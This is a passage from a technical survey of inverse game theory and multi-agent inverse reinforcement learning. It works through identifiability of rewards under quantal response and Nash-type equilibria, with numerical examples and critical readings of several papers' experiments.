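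The reason is that exact equilibrium play already reveals the ratio. Without noise, both players would choose action 1 with the same probability, $\theta_2/(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, or about 33% here. Only the gap between $p$ and $q$, the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose action 1, shows the size of the payoffs. Solving the equations means dividing by $p-q$, which is 0.1 in the example. As the players become more precise, this gap shrinks and the estimate of the size gets worse.

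If both players choose each action half the time, the gap is zero. Both equations then reduce to $\theta_1=\theta_2$, so the payoffs could be 1 and 1, 100 and 100, or −5 and −5. The size and sign of the payoffs can't be recovered from the noise here because neither action is better than the other.

### What the features exclude

The example relies on knowing that mismatches pay nothing. Without that assumption there are four unknown payoffs and still only two equations. Both of these games have the observed play as their QRE at $\lambda=1$:

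$$\begin{pmatrix}8.36&0\\0&4.16\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-4.24&5.40\\8.40&0.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second game, player 1 wants to mismatch. We can't tell the two games apart by watching more rounds against the same opponent, but we could by watching player 1 face a new one. For example, if the new player 2 always chose action 1, player 1 would usually match in the first game and mismatch in the second.

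The same problem arises in every one-shot game with unrestricted payoffs, because there are always fewer equations than payoffs. So the rank condition can hold only if the features rule out most payoff matrices in advance. The analyst has to supply this restricted family of matrices, and noisy play then identifies the size and sign of the payoffs within it.

### From Q-values to rewards

In a Markov game the same equations hold in every state, with Q-values in place of payoffs. Liao and colleagues consider games that last a fixed number of steps, $H$, and allow the policies, rewards and transition probabilities to differ from step to step. The data are $T$ recorded games, or episodes. For each step $h$, their algorithm does the following:

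1. Estimate both policies by counting how often each player chose each action in each state.
2. Solve the linear equations for the weights $\theta_h$, which give the Q-function $Q_h$. Average it over the two policies and add the entropy terms to get the value function $V_h$.
3. Estimate the expected value of the next state, $\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')]$, for each state and joint action.
4. Subtract the discounted result from the Q-function to get the reward $R_h$.

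The transition probabilities are needed only for this final conversion from Q-values to rewards. An analyst who just wants to know which actions the players currently prefer doesn't need them.

To illustrate the conversion, suppose that 8.36 and 4.16 are Q-values in some state of a game with no fixed end. Player 1's average Q-value there is 2.75. Adding player 1's entropy, 0.67, and subtracting player 2's, 0.61, gives a state value of 2.81. Suppose also that a match on action 1 returns the players to this state, every other outcome ends the game, and $\gamma=0.9$. The immediate reward for that match is then $8.36-0.9\times2.81=5.83$, and the other rewards equal their Q-values. An analyst who believed that the players returned only half the time would infer a reward of 7.10 for the match from the same play.

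For step 3, Liao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features as the rewards. They can then use ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) to predict the estimated value of the next state from the features of the current state and joint action. This requires only recorded trajectories, not a simulator or a table of transition probabilities.

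### The rank condition in Markov games

Because the weights $\theta_h$ are the same in every state, the equations from different states can be combined. In the running example, this gives 80 equations at each step for only $d$ unknown weights. Liao and colleagues state that the Q-function is unique exactly when the combined matrix has rank $d$, and that the reward at step $h$ is unique exactly when this holds at step $h$ and every later step. (Steps $h$ and $h+1$ are enough, because $R_h$ depends only on $Q_h$ and $V_{h+1}$.)

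This is consistent with the single-agent result that noisy behaviour always leaves one free number per state, because the features remove that freedom by assumption. Potential shaping changes all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which cancels from every equation above. The rank condition can therefore hold only if no combination of the features depends on the state alone, so that the model can't express such a change. If the true reward contains a shaping term that the features can't express, the method can't detect it from play.

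Under Liao and colleagues' own assumptions, the rank condition can in fact never hold. They assume that $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\pi_h(s')$ for some vectors $\pi_h(s')$. The probabilities of all next states must sum to 1, so

$$\phi(s,a,b)^\top\sum_{s'}\pi_h(s')=1\quad\text{for every }s,a,b.$$

Some combination of the features is therefore constant. Constants cancel from the equations, so the rank is at most $d-1$. Adding a constant $c_h$ to every Q-value at step $h$ changes the reward at that step by $c_h-\gamma c_{h+1}$, whatever the players do. So if the rank is $d-1$, the reward is identifiable up to one constant per step, which has no effect on play.

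### Confidence sets

When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues return a set of rewards instead of a single one. In the one-shot game, with estimates $\hat X$ and $\hat y$ from $N$ observed rounds, the set contains every $\theta$ that nearly satisfies the equations and isn't too large:

$$\|\hat X\theta-\lambda\hat y\|^2\le\kappa,\qquad \|\theta\|^2\le M.$$

The tolerance $\kappa$ allows for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The limit $M$ is needed because the feasible weights would otherwise extend to infinity, as they do along the line $\theta_1=\theta_2$ in the example with uniform play. With a suitable $\kappa$, the set contains every feasible $\theta$ with high probability, and its distance from the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For Markov games, the algorithm builds such a set at every step and converts each member into a reward.

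Someone who needs a single reward still has to choose one. Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the weights with the smallest norm, which makes the estimate more stable. But for uniform play, the smallest weights on the line $\theta_1=\theta_2$ are both zero, so the method returns a game in which every outcome has the same reward.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For Markov games, the estimated set of rewards is guaranteed to approach the true feasible set at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. The distance between the sets is the largest error in any single reward. The main term of the bound grows with $|\mathcal S|(m+n)$.

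To get an error bound that holds in every state, Liao and colleagues assume that every state occurs with probability at least $C$ at every step, so $C$ can't exceed $1/|\mathcal S|$. The assumption excludes any game that always starts from the same position, because the other states then have probability zero at the first step. The features also have to vary enough in the data for the regression to separate their effects.

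The guarantee begins only after a minimum number of episodes, which includes the term

$$\frac{16\max(m,n)}{C\,\xi^2}\log\frac{4H|\mathcal S|}{\delta}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the smallest probability of any action and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10 equally common states, 10 steps, five actions each, $\xi=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound comes to about 2.9 million episodes. It is probably far from tight, but its dependence on $\xi$ reflects the difficulty of estimating log ratios for rare actions.

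A variant of the method doesn't require frequent observations of every state. It assumes that each player's policy is a softmax in known features of that player's own action, then fits the policy by maximum likelihood, so that data from common states inform the estimates for rare ones. The guarantee then covers the average error across states, weighted by how often each state occurs. However, the correct features for player 1's policy are usually the payoff features averaged over player 2's policy, and the analyst doesn't know that policy in advance. The variant therefore replaces the coverage assumption with another strong assumption, that the correct features are known.

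### Accurate play from inaccurate rewards

Liao and colleagues first tested the method on one-shot games with $\lambda=2$, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds and repeating each test 100 times. The rank condition held in a game with two features, where one player had four actions and the other had six. The errors in the weights and payoffs fell at roughly the predicted rate.

The other game had six actions for each player and six features. That gives ten equations for six unknowns, which doesn't rule out identifying the weights, but Liao and colleagues report that several sets of weights fit. As the theory implies, the predicted play converged to the true play, but the estimated payoffs didn't converge to the true payoffs. Accurate predictions in the original game are therefore no evidence that the reward is right.

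The Markov-game test had four states, five actions for each player, six steps and two features. The table gives errors averaged over 100 repetitions. The error in play is the distance between each player's predicted and true probabilities, summed over the players.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
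| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

If an error falls at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate, ten times as much data should divide it by about 3.2. The error in play fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the prediction, but the error in rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7 and seems to be levelling off. Liao and colleagues conclude that their reward estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as data accumulate, but the reward errors don't support this. An unidentified constant at each step could produce the same pattern. The pattern doesn't contradict the theorem that the estimated *set* approaches the feasible set, because a reward picked from that set can remain far from the true one.

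### When the temperature is unknown

If the analyst doesn't know the temperature $\lambda$, which we have so far taken as known, many payoffs fit the example with play of 40% and 30%. They include 16.73 and 8.33 at $\lambda=2$, and 4.18 and 2.08 at $\lambda=0.5$. Careful players with little at stake behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake. The same is true in a Markov game, where play depends only on the ratio of Q-values to temperature. Multiplying all rewards and the temperature by $k$ also multiplies every Q-value by $k$, so play doesn't change.

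In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed resolve this by assuming that the analyst knows the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|=C$. Their method, normalised least squares, first solves the equations as if $\lambda$ were 1. This gives an estimate of $\theta/\lambda$, which they call $\hat\theta_{LS}$. They then rescale it to the assumed length:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{C}{\|\hat\theta_{LS}\|},\qquad \hat\theta=\hat\lambda\,\hat\theta_{LS}.$$

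In the example, $\hat\theta_{LS}$ is $(8.36,\,4.16)$, with length 9.34. If the analyst assumes $C=1$, the temperature is 0.107 and the payoffs are 0.90 and 0.45. Assuming $C=10$ makes all three numbers ten times larger. Virk and colleagues correctly prove that the weights and temperature are unique exactly when the rank condition holds and at least one player's play isn't uniform, but the data determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature. The scale comes entirely from $C$, so assuming that $C$ is known is no weaker than assuming that $\lambda$ is known.

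An analyst may sometimes have better grounds for a different normalisation, since one known payoff is enough to fix the scale. If the players bet real money and a match on action 2 pays \$10, the temperature in the example must be about 2.40 and a match on action 1 must be worth about \$20.09.

The scale of the rewards matters when an outside payoff of known size, such as a fine, is added to the game. Without knowing the scale, one can still predict play after a change in the rules, provided the players stay equally noisy relative to the stakes.

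### Tests with the wrong temperature

Virk and colleagues compared their method with one that uses the same linear equations but assumes a fixed temperature. They generated one-shot games with ten actions each, five features, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. Each estimate used 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Temperature | Average error in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised least squares | Estimated | 0.12 |
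| Fixed temperature | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Fixed temperature | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed temperature | 4 | 1.04 |

The two large errors follow directly from the wrong temperatures. The true weight vector has length 1, so halving the temperature, which halves the estimated weights, produces an error of 0.5. Doubling the temperature doubles the weights and produces an error of 1. The test therefore confirms that the scale ambiguity is real, but the comparison is uneven because the new method, normalised least squares, was given the correct length while its competitor was given the wrong temperature. With half the correct length, normalised least squares would also have been wrong by about 0.5. Its small advantage over the method with the correct temperature probably also comes from being given the true length, which removes any error in length.

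In another of their tests, the method estimated the relative sizes of the weights accurately even when it was given the wrong length. The test used games with 20 actions each and eight features, with lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. A fixed-temperature method would also get the relative sizes right, because both methods solve the same equations before setting the scale.

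### Known and estimated dynamics

For Markov games with an infinite horizon, Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in the weights, temperature and rewards shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the total number of samples. The theorem assumes that $P$ is known, and that every state keeps recurring and every action is played with at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the analyst knows the length of the weight vector for the Q-function. This is harder to justify than assuming that the size of the rewards is known, because Q-values also depend on the dynamics, the discount factor and the players' future noise.

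They tested the case of unknown $P$ by simulation, in games with eight states, five actions per player, six features, $\gamma=0.9$ and a temperature of 1.5. Over 50 trials, estimating $P$ from the recorded transitions made little difference. The reward error fell in proportion to $K^{-0.48}$ with estimated dynamics and $K^{-0.50}$ with known dynamics.

This was a favourable test for two reasons. Virk and colleagues drew the same number of samples in every state, whereas real trajectories can hardly visit some states at all. The states also had similar values. Each Q-value was a random number with a standard deviation of about 1, but a state's value is roughly an average of 25 of them, so it varied by only about 0.2 from state to state. If all states are worth about the same, mistaking one next state for another hardly changes the recovered reward. Errors in $P$ would matter much more in a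 game where one move leads to a win and another to a loss.

### How much depends on the model

Both methods recover rewards accurately if the features are right and the players follow a QRE exactly. The simulations used data from computed QREs, usually with the correct features. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* also constructs its Markov games to fit the features. It first generates a Q-function that is linear in the features, then works backwards to a reward that produces it. Outside a simulation, the reward comes first, so an analyst would need features that describe the solution of the game, including everything the players expect to happen later.

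Virk and colleagues did test one failure of this assumption by leaving out one of the five features in their one-shot games. The errors still fell as the data grew, and the predicted play stayed close to the true play. But play in these games was nearly uniform. At a temperature of 2, with payoffs of this size, predicting that every action is equally likely would give an error of only about 0.06 per player on a scale from 0 to 1. The features were also independent random numbers. In practice, an omitted feature is often correlated with the remaining ones, and the weights on those features would then absorb part of its effect.

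The QRE assumption is harder to defend for people. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) uses a standard example from the study of choice, in which a traveller likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally. Softmax choice gives each a probability of one third, but someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. An analyst who assumes a softmax with $\lambda=1$ will wrongly conclude from this behaviour that the car is worth $\log 2\approx0.69$ more than either bus, and will become more confident in that error with more data.

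Their remedy is to group similar actions and to give each stage of the game its own noise level, which they learn along with the payoffs. Their earlier method fixed the noise level at 1 and learned only the payoffs. It computed the QRE for a guess at the payoffs, compared it with the observed actions, and adjusted the guess by gradient descent. The newer model fits more kinds of behaviour, but the analyst has to know the groups in advance.

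Ling and colleagues also consider players who differ in skill. In a symmetric game of rock-paper-scissors where some wins pay more than others, a strong and a weak player choose different strategies. If both players had the same temperature, no symmetric set of payoffs could produce this difference. An analyst who knows that the game is symmetric can therefore detect unequal noise in the data.

Without such knowledge, unequal noise can distort the relative payoffs as well as their scale. In the two-by-two example, if player 1's temperature is 1 and player 2's is 2, the same play implies payoffs of 14.30 and 6.71, a ratio of 2.13 instead of 2.01. Fixing the length of $\theta$ doesn't correct this, because the ratio depends on the difference in noise. With at least $d+1$ independent equations, an analyst could in principle estimate both temperatures up to a common scale, but the two-by-two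 game has only two equations for two payoffs.

Extra equations also let an analyst check the model. In the two-by-two game, any two unequal frequencies give an exact solution, so even players who choose from habit would appear to have well-defined payoffs. In the game with four and six actions and two features, two weights have to satisfy eight equations. If no weights come close to satisfying all of them, the confidence set is empty, and either the features or the equilibrium assumption must be wrong. An analyst who rejects exact equilibrium needs a method that doesn't assume it, such as the one *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, 2025) proposes.

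## What can be recovered when each player has its own reward?

In a general-sum game, a single observed equilibrium is consistent with a wide range of rewards for each player, as the stag hunt example showed. The methods in this section narrow that range by making further assumptions. Most assume that the players reach a particular kind of equilibrium, and most require the transition probabilities and the players' complete policies.

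### One player at a time

Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, extended Ng and Russell's method to players at a Nash equilibrium. They showed that when the analyst knows every policy, the problem splits into one single-agent problem per player. With $\mu$ and $\nu$ for the two players' policies, player 1's reward only has to satisfy

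$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a,b)\ \le\ V_1(s)\quad\text{for every state }s\text{ and action }a.$$

Player 2's reward doesn't appear, and the conditions are linear in $R_1$, just as they were for a single agent.

Many rewards meet the conditions, so the method chooses one by linear programming. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) restates the program for rewards that depend on actions as well as states. The program maximises the margin between $V_1(s)$ and the value of the best action that player 1 doesn't use, summed over states, minus a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards. It also needs a cap on each reward, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the objective.

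Suppose the analyst sees (Stag, Stag), limits rewards to between −1 and 1, and sets a small penalty. The program gives player 1 a reward of 1 for the observed outcome, −1 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 0 for the two outcomes that don't appear in the inequality. In the true game, hunting hare while the other hunts stag is player 1's second-best outcome, worth 3, but the program makes it the worst because that gives the widest margin.

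In matching pennies, the method returns nothing useful. Both players use both actions, so there is no margin to maximise, and the penalty sets every reward to zero.

### Five kinds of equilibrium

Lin and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity by specifying more about how the players coordinate. They consider five assumptions for two-player games, each of which gives conditions that are linear in the rewards if the analyst knows $P$. The table leaves out the state $s$.

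| Assumption | Conditions in every state |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No joint action has a higher total: $V_1+V_2\ge Q_1(a,b)+Q_2(a,b)$ |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and neither player loses if the other changes its action: $\sum_a\mu(a)Q_1(a,b)\ge V_1$ and $\sum_b\nu(b)Q_2(a,b)\ge V_2$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | Each player gets its own maximum: $V_i\ge Q_i(a,b)$ for both players |
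| Correlated equilibrium | No player gains by departing from its recommended action |
| Nash equilibrium | No player gains by changing its policy alone |

For the last two, they also assume that the players reach the equilibrium with the highest total game value, $V_1+V_2$.

In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is a coordination equilibrium because it gives each hunter 4, the most either can earn. It is also the cooperative strategy and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward. (Hare, Hare) is an adversarial equilibrium because a hunter who chooses Hare earns 3 instead of 2 if the other switches to Stag.

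A stronger assumption gives the analyst more inequalities. With five actions per player and pure strategies, the Nash conditions give four comparisons per player in each state, while a coordination equilibrium gives 24, one for each joint action the players didn't choose. The cooperative strategy also gives 24, but only for the sum of the two rewards. As with Natarajan and colleagues' controller, the analyst can't tell from the data how the players divide that sum.

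### Choosing a reward

For the first three assumptions, Lin and colleagues reuse the quadratic program from the zero-sum case, with a prior mean $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ for each player:

$$\min_{R_1,R_2}\ \tfrac12\sum_i(R_i-m_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(R_i-m_i)\quad\text{subject to the conditions in the table.}$$

They justify this by arguing that a game has at most one adversarial and one coordination equilibrium. Strictly, only the equilibrium values are unique. For example, if two players each earn 1 for matching, both ways of matching are coordination equilibria.

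The adversarial conditions on player 1's reward are exactly the minimax conditions of a zero-sum game, and no condition links the two players' rewards. The adversarial method therefore amounts to running the zero-sum method twice, once for each player.

The highest-total assumption is harder to express, because changing the rewards also changes which other equilibria exist. Lin and colleagues replace it with a preference. Write $V=V_1+V_2$ for the total value of the observed play, and let $y(s)$ be the highest total the players could reach by coordinating perfectly for one step and then returning to that play. The program is

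$$\max_{R_1,R_2,y}\ \sum_s\Big[V(s)-\kappa\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad y(s)\ge V(s),\quad y(s)\ge Q_1(s,a,b)+Q_2(s,a,b),$$

together with the Nash or correlated-equilibrium conditions. The first term keeps the rewards away from zero. The second, with weight $\kappa$, favours rewards under which the players would gain little from coordinating. A further penalty favours rewards with many zeros.

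In the supporting theorem, the rewards are fixed, and the equilibrium with the highest total reward is the one closest to full cooperation by a certain measure. The program instead fixes the play and varies the rewards. Suppose two suspects betray each other although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium, so it has the highest total of any equilibrium, and the assumption holds. But with rewards capped at 1 and a small penalty, the program gives each suspect 1 for mutual betrayal and 0 for everything else. These rewards make mutual betrayal the best outcome for both suspects, so the recovered game is no longer a dilemma.

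A Markov game may also have no equilibrium with the highest total in *every* state. Suppose player 1 can end the game, which gives 0.5 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, or continue to a second state. There the players can settle on a good equilibrium that gives each of them 1 or a bad one that gives them nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$, player 1 continues if it expects the good equilibrium, because its discounted reward of 0.9 is more than 0.5. An equilibrium therefore reaches the total of 10.5 in the first state only if the players would settle on a bad enough outcome in the second.

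### Walking home on a grid

Lin and colleagues tested four of the five methods on two games in which two agents walk to their homes on a 3×3 grid. The agents have separate homes in the first game but share one in the second, where two barriers also make some downward moves fail half the time. An agent earns 1 for reaching home, which ends the game, but in the coordination version both must arrive together to earn anything. The analyst knows the transition probabilities, both agents' complete policies and the kind of equilibrium.

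They compared each method with Reddy and colleagues' program and with a single-agent method that treats the other player as part of the environment. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the rewards, after rescaling the recovered rewards to run from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the error for the first game, then the second.

| How the agents play | Matching method | Single-agent method | Reddy and colleagues |
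|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.0013, 0.0000 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

The Nash conditions alone can't produce an error of zero, because when each player has four actions, pure Nash play leaves three quarters of each player's rewards unconstrained. The analyst supplied the rest of the information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, crediting strong prior information and careful tuning of the penalties, along with noise-free movement and exact equilibrium policies. That tuning would be much harder without the true rewards to compare against.

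They also tested whether the rewards recovered from cooperative play were good enough for an agent to use in cooperating with another. Agent B computed a new policy from the recovered rewards and played with agent A, which kept its old policy. In the first game, the average squared shortfall in total value was 0.099 with the matching method and 0.197 with Reddy and colleagues' method. These differ by only a factor of two, although the errors in the rewards differed by a factor of about 70. This is probably because several joint routes are equally good, so even with an accurate reward, B can choose one that doesn't fit A's.

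The Nash method was also sensitive to gaps in the data. When Lin and colleagues replaced the policies in one of the first game's 72 states with random moves, the error rose from 0 to 0.05. With ten such states it was 0.12, higher than the error of Reddy and colleagues' method with complete data. Filling a gap with random moves adds a strong assumption, because under the Nash conditions a player who uses every action must be indifferent between them.

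They tested the adversarial method on the soccer game from the zero-sum experiments, without specifying that the players' rewards were opposed. With the most informative prior, a player using the recovered rewards won 25.3% of rounds and lost 24.8% against an opponent using the true rewards. With the least informative prior, the player never won. Overall, the method performed about as well as the zero-sum method, as expected, since the two solve the same problem for each player. A player using its rewards never lost a round to one using Reddy and colleagues' rewards, but their program does not include the priors, which accounted for much of the adversarial method's success here.

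### Assuming the wrong equilibrium

Reddy and colleagues' method assumes plain Nash play throughout, yet its error in the grid results is about 0.10 whether the agents play a Nash equilibrium or cooperate. Most of that error must therefore come from how the method chooses among feasible rewards, rather than from assuming the wrong equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, suppose the hunters settle on (Hare, Hare), which pays them 2 each, when (Stag, Stag) would pay 4 each. An analyst who assumes a cooperative strategy will conclude that (Hare, Hare) has the higher total reward. One who assumes a coordination equilibrium will conclude that each hunter likes (Hare, Hare) at least as much as any other outcome. Both conclusions are false, and both sets of conditions exclude the true rewards, so the program cannot select them. The plain Nash conditions allow the true rewards but don't determine which of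 the two outcomes is better.

More data from the same equilibrium won't expose the mistake. If the players use pure strategies, a reward that gives each player 1 for its own observed action and 0 for any other satisfies all five sets of conditions in any Markov game, so the data can't rule out any of the five assumptions. Lin and colleagues accept that the analyst has to know the equilibrium concept from some other source. An analyst who isn't sure that the players reached the best equilibrium is safer with the plain Nash conditions, although they leave a larger feasible set.

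### Predicting play through regret

An analyst who wants to predict what players will do may not need to settle on one reward. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, extend their 2011 method for predicting play in one-shot games without computing a Nash equilibrium. They assume that utility is linear in known features with unknown weights $w$, which all players share unless the analyst adds separate features for each player.

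The method uses regret, which is what a player would have gained by following a different rule. Suppose drivers who took the motorway would have taken five minutes longer and used 0.3 litres less fuel on the back road. The regret features for switching are then (5, −0.3). The analyst can calculate these from the data without knowing how drivers weigh time against fuel.

Write $r_f(\sigma)$ for the average regret features of a deviation $f$ when joint play follows the distribution $\sigma$. Waugh and colleagues require the predicted distribution $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed one, *whatever the weights are*:

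$$\max_f\ w^\top r_f(\hat\sigma)\ \le\ \max_f\ w^\top r_f(\sigma)\quad\text{for every }w.$$

They prove that this requirement, which appears to impose infinitely many conditions, holds exactly when each $r_f(\hat\sigma)$ is a weighted average of the observed regret features. These constraints are linear in the prediction and the averaging weights. The method picks the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them.

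If the observed play is close to a correlated equilibrium under the true weights, the predicted play is too, even though the analyst never learns those weights. Solving the problem produces a separate weight vector for each deviation, so it doesn't recover a single reward function.

The method needs little data because it estimates only the regret features, not the probability of every outcome. A simulated game in which seven drivers choose between four routes has over 16,000 outcomes, but only 84 ways for a driver to switch from one route to another. With four features, the theory requires about 480 observations to estimate every regret to within a tenth of its range with 95% confidence. In practice, the method came close to its best performance after 16 observations, while counting outcomes needed 10,000 to do better.

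It also transferred to changed games better than logistic regression did. Its prediction error (log loss) after Waugh and colleagues added a new highway was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression and about 2.7 for a perfect prediction.

In one of two tests on real decisions, students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. The regret method clearly beat logistic regression when both used only expected payoffs. Adding features of past play narrowed the gap, and logistic regression was then better with small samples.

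The other test used 15 years of records on six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a baseline that ignored all features of the counties, the regret method reduced the error by 6.3%, a single-agent inverse method by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would open or close a hotel, but the regret method was better at predicting which chain would do so, where competition between the chains should matter most.

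The method treats all correlated equilibria alike, so it can't learn that a group prefers the one with the highest total utility. The simulated drivers had this preference, which is why counting eventually outperformed the method. Waugh and colleagues suggest also matching the players' average utility features, which preserves the observed total. They leave Markov games to future work.

### Finding rewards is easier than finding equilibria

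Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, but a linear program can find utilities that explain a known one. *Inverse Game Theory: Learning Utilities in Succinct Games* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2015) studies how far this advantage extends to games with many players.

The difficulty is the size of each player's utility table, which has over a million entries in a game with 20 players and two actions each. If the analyst knows that a player's utility depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 16 entries are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that an analyst can find suitable utilities in polynomial time for many games with a known structure of this kind, including traffic games where delay depends on the number of cars on each road. The observed play can be any correlated equilibrium with a compact description, including any Nash equilibrium.

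If the analyst also has to work out the structure, such as who cares about whom, the problem becomes NP-hard. The proof encodes logical formulas as games. Choosing which player is connected in each game corresponds to choosing which part of each clause to make true, and the utilities are consistent only if those choices don't contradict each other.

The positive result is for finding *some* utilities that fit the observed behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero answer but still allows constant utilities in some games. Observing the same players in several games, for example with different roads closed, adds inequalities and shrinks the set of feasible utilities. Cui selects the incenter of that set to try to make the answer as robust as possible to the observed behaviour.

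### A contest between rewards and deviations

The equilibrium conditions can also be written as a min-max problem. Let the rewards depend on parameters $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be the observed policies:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\pi_1',\dots,\pi_n'}\ \sum_i\Big(V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\Big).$$

The inner problem is to find each player's most profitable deviation under given rewards. Like the Nash gap, the total gain from these deviations is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, so the outer problem is to find reward parameters that make it zero.

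Wang and Klabjan's method had to approximate an equilibrium for each candidate reward. Here, finding a player's best deviation is an ordinary single-agent problem because the opponents' policies stay fixed. If the rewards are linear in $\theta$, the function to minimise is convex. The objective is linear in the deviations when they are described by how often each state-action pair occurs, discounted over time. An algorithm can then improve the rewards and the deviations in alternating small steps and reach a solution in polynomial time. Adversarial neural-network methods also optimise a reward against a policy, but that policy imitates the players.

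The analyst must know the observed policies and be able to calculate each player's reward for any $\theta$, state and joint action. The analyst doesn't need a table of transition probabilities, because a simulator can be used to estimate the reward from each deviation. If the analyst has only recorded games, the policies are also unknown. The objective then multiplies unknown rewards by unknown policies and is no longer convex in general.

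None of this reduces the ambiguity. Zero rewards still give a perfect score, so the analyst has to exclude them, for example by fixing one of the parameters.

### Continuous movement

Cars and robots choose speeds and steering angles from a continuous range, so a table can't list all their joint actions. The standard approach is to assume noisy play and approximate the rewards with quadratic functions.

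Suppose a driver would like to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match a neighbouring car. If $u$ is the driver's speed and $u_2$ the neighbour's, the cost is

$$\tfrac c2(u-30)^2+\tfrac k2(u-u_2)^2,$$

with unknown weights $c$ and $k$. A softmax policy with $\lambda=1$ is then a bell curve with variance $1/(c+k)$ and mean $(30c+k\bar u_2)/(c+k)$, where $\bar u_2$ is the neighbour's average speed.

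Suppose the driver averages 28 with a standard deviation of 2, and the neighbour averages 20. The standard deviation gives $c+k=0.25$, and the averages then give $k=0.05$ and $c=0.2$. If the neighbour slows to 10, the model predicts that the driver will slow to 26. A method that ignored the neighbour would give 28 as the driver's preferred speed.

This works only because the neighbour's average speed differs from the driver's preferred speed. If the neighbour also averaged 30, the driver's average would be 30 for any weights, and the analyst could recover only the sum of the weights from the data. Even when the two speeds differ, the analyst can't learn how much the driver minds the neighbour's speed for its own sake, since the driver can't change it.

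The same calculation works over many steps when costs are quadratic and dynamics are linear. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers cooperative players, players who commit to a plan in advance and players who react to each new state. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) treats a continuous-time version.

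Real driving has nonlinear dynamics and rewards that aren't quadratic, so *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) uses a second-order expansion of each agent's reward and a linear approximation of the known dynamics near the recorded trajectory. Working backwards from the last step then gives each agent's policy as a normal distribution centred on its best action. The algorithm adjusts the reward parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Because it doesn't run reinforcement learning or search for equilibria far from the data, it needs much less computation than methods that do.

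Neumeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can bias the estimates. A single bell curve also can't describe a driver who might pass an obstacle on either side but never goes through the middle. In simulations with two agents, the method recovered the true rewards accurately.

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, make similar approximations but solve the game for each guess at the costs. They call their solution an entropic cost equilibrium, which is a QRE with continuous actions and $\lambda=1$. Their Q-function leaves out the future entropy bonuses, but this makes no difference in linear-quadratic games, where the amount of noise is the same in every state. For other games, they solve a series of linear-quadratic approximations to find a locally valid equilibrium.

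The costs are linear in known features, such as distance to a goal or to another car. The algorithm compares the average features under the current solution with those in the demonstrations, changes the feature weights to reduce the difference, and solves the game again. It needs known dynamics but doesn't need the agents' policies in advance.

Mehr and colleagues recovered costs more accurately than a standard single-agent method did in simulations where two or three agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On INTERACTION, a set of recordings of real traffic from several countries, modelling the interaction between drivers also improved predictions of what they did. The accuracy was very close to that of the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed formula for how drivers follow the car ahead.

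Matching a good hand-designed model with learned costs is an achievement, but following another car is a fairly one-sided interaction, because the driver behind reacts much more than the driver in front. The recorded drivers' true costs are unknown, so this test can support the predictions but can't show that the recovered costs are correct.

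## How do neural-network methods learn rewards without a model?

The methods for continuous movement still need equations that describe how the cars or robots move. Neural-network methods try to do without them. They represent the reward with a network and use sampled next states instead of the transition probabilities $P$. Some samples come from recordings, but most methods also collect samples by letting learners act in the environment or a simulator.

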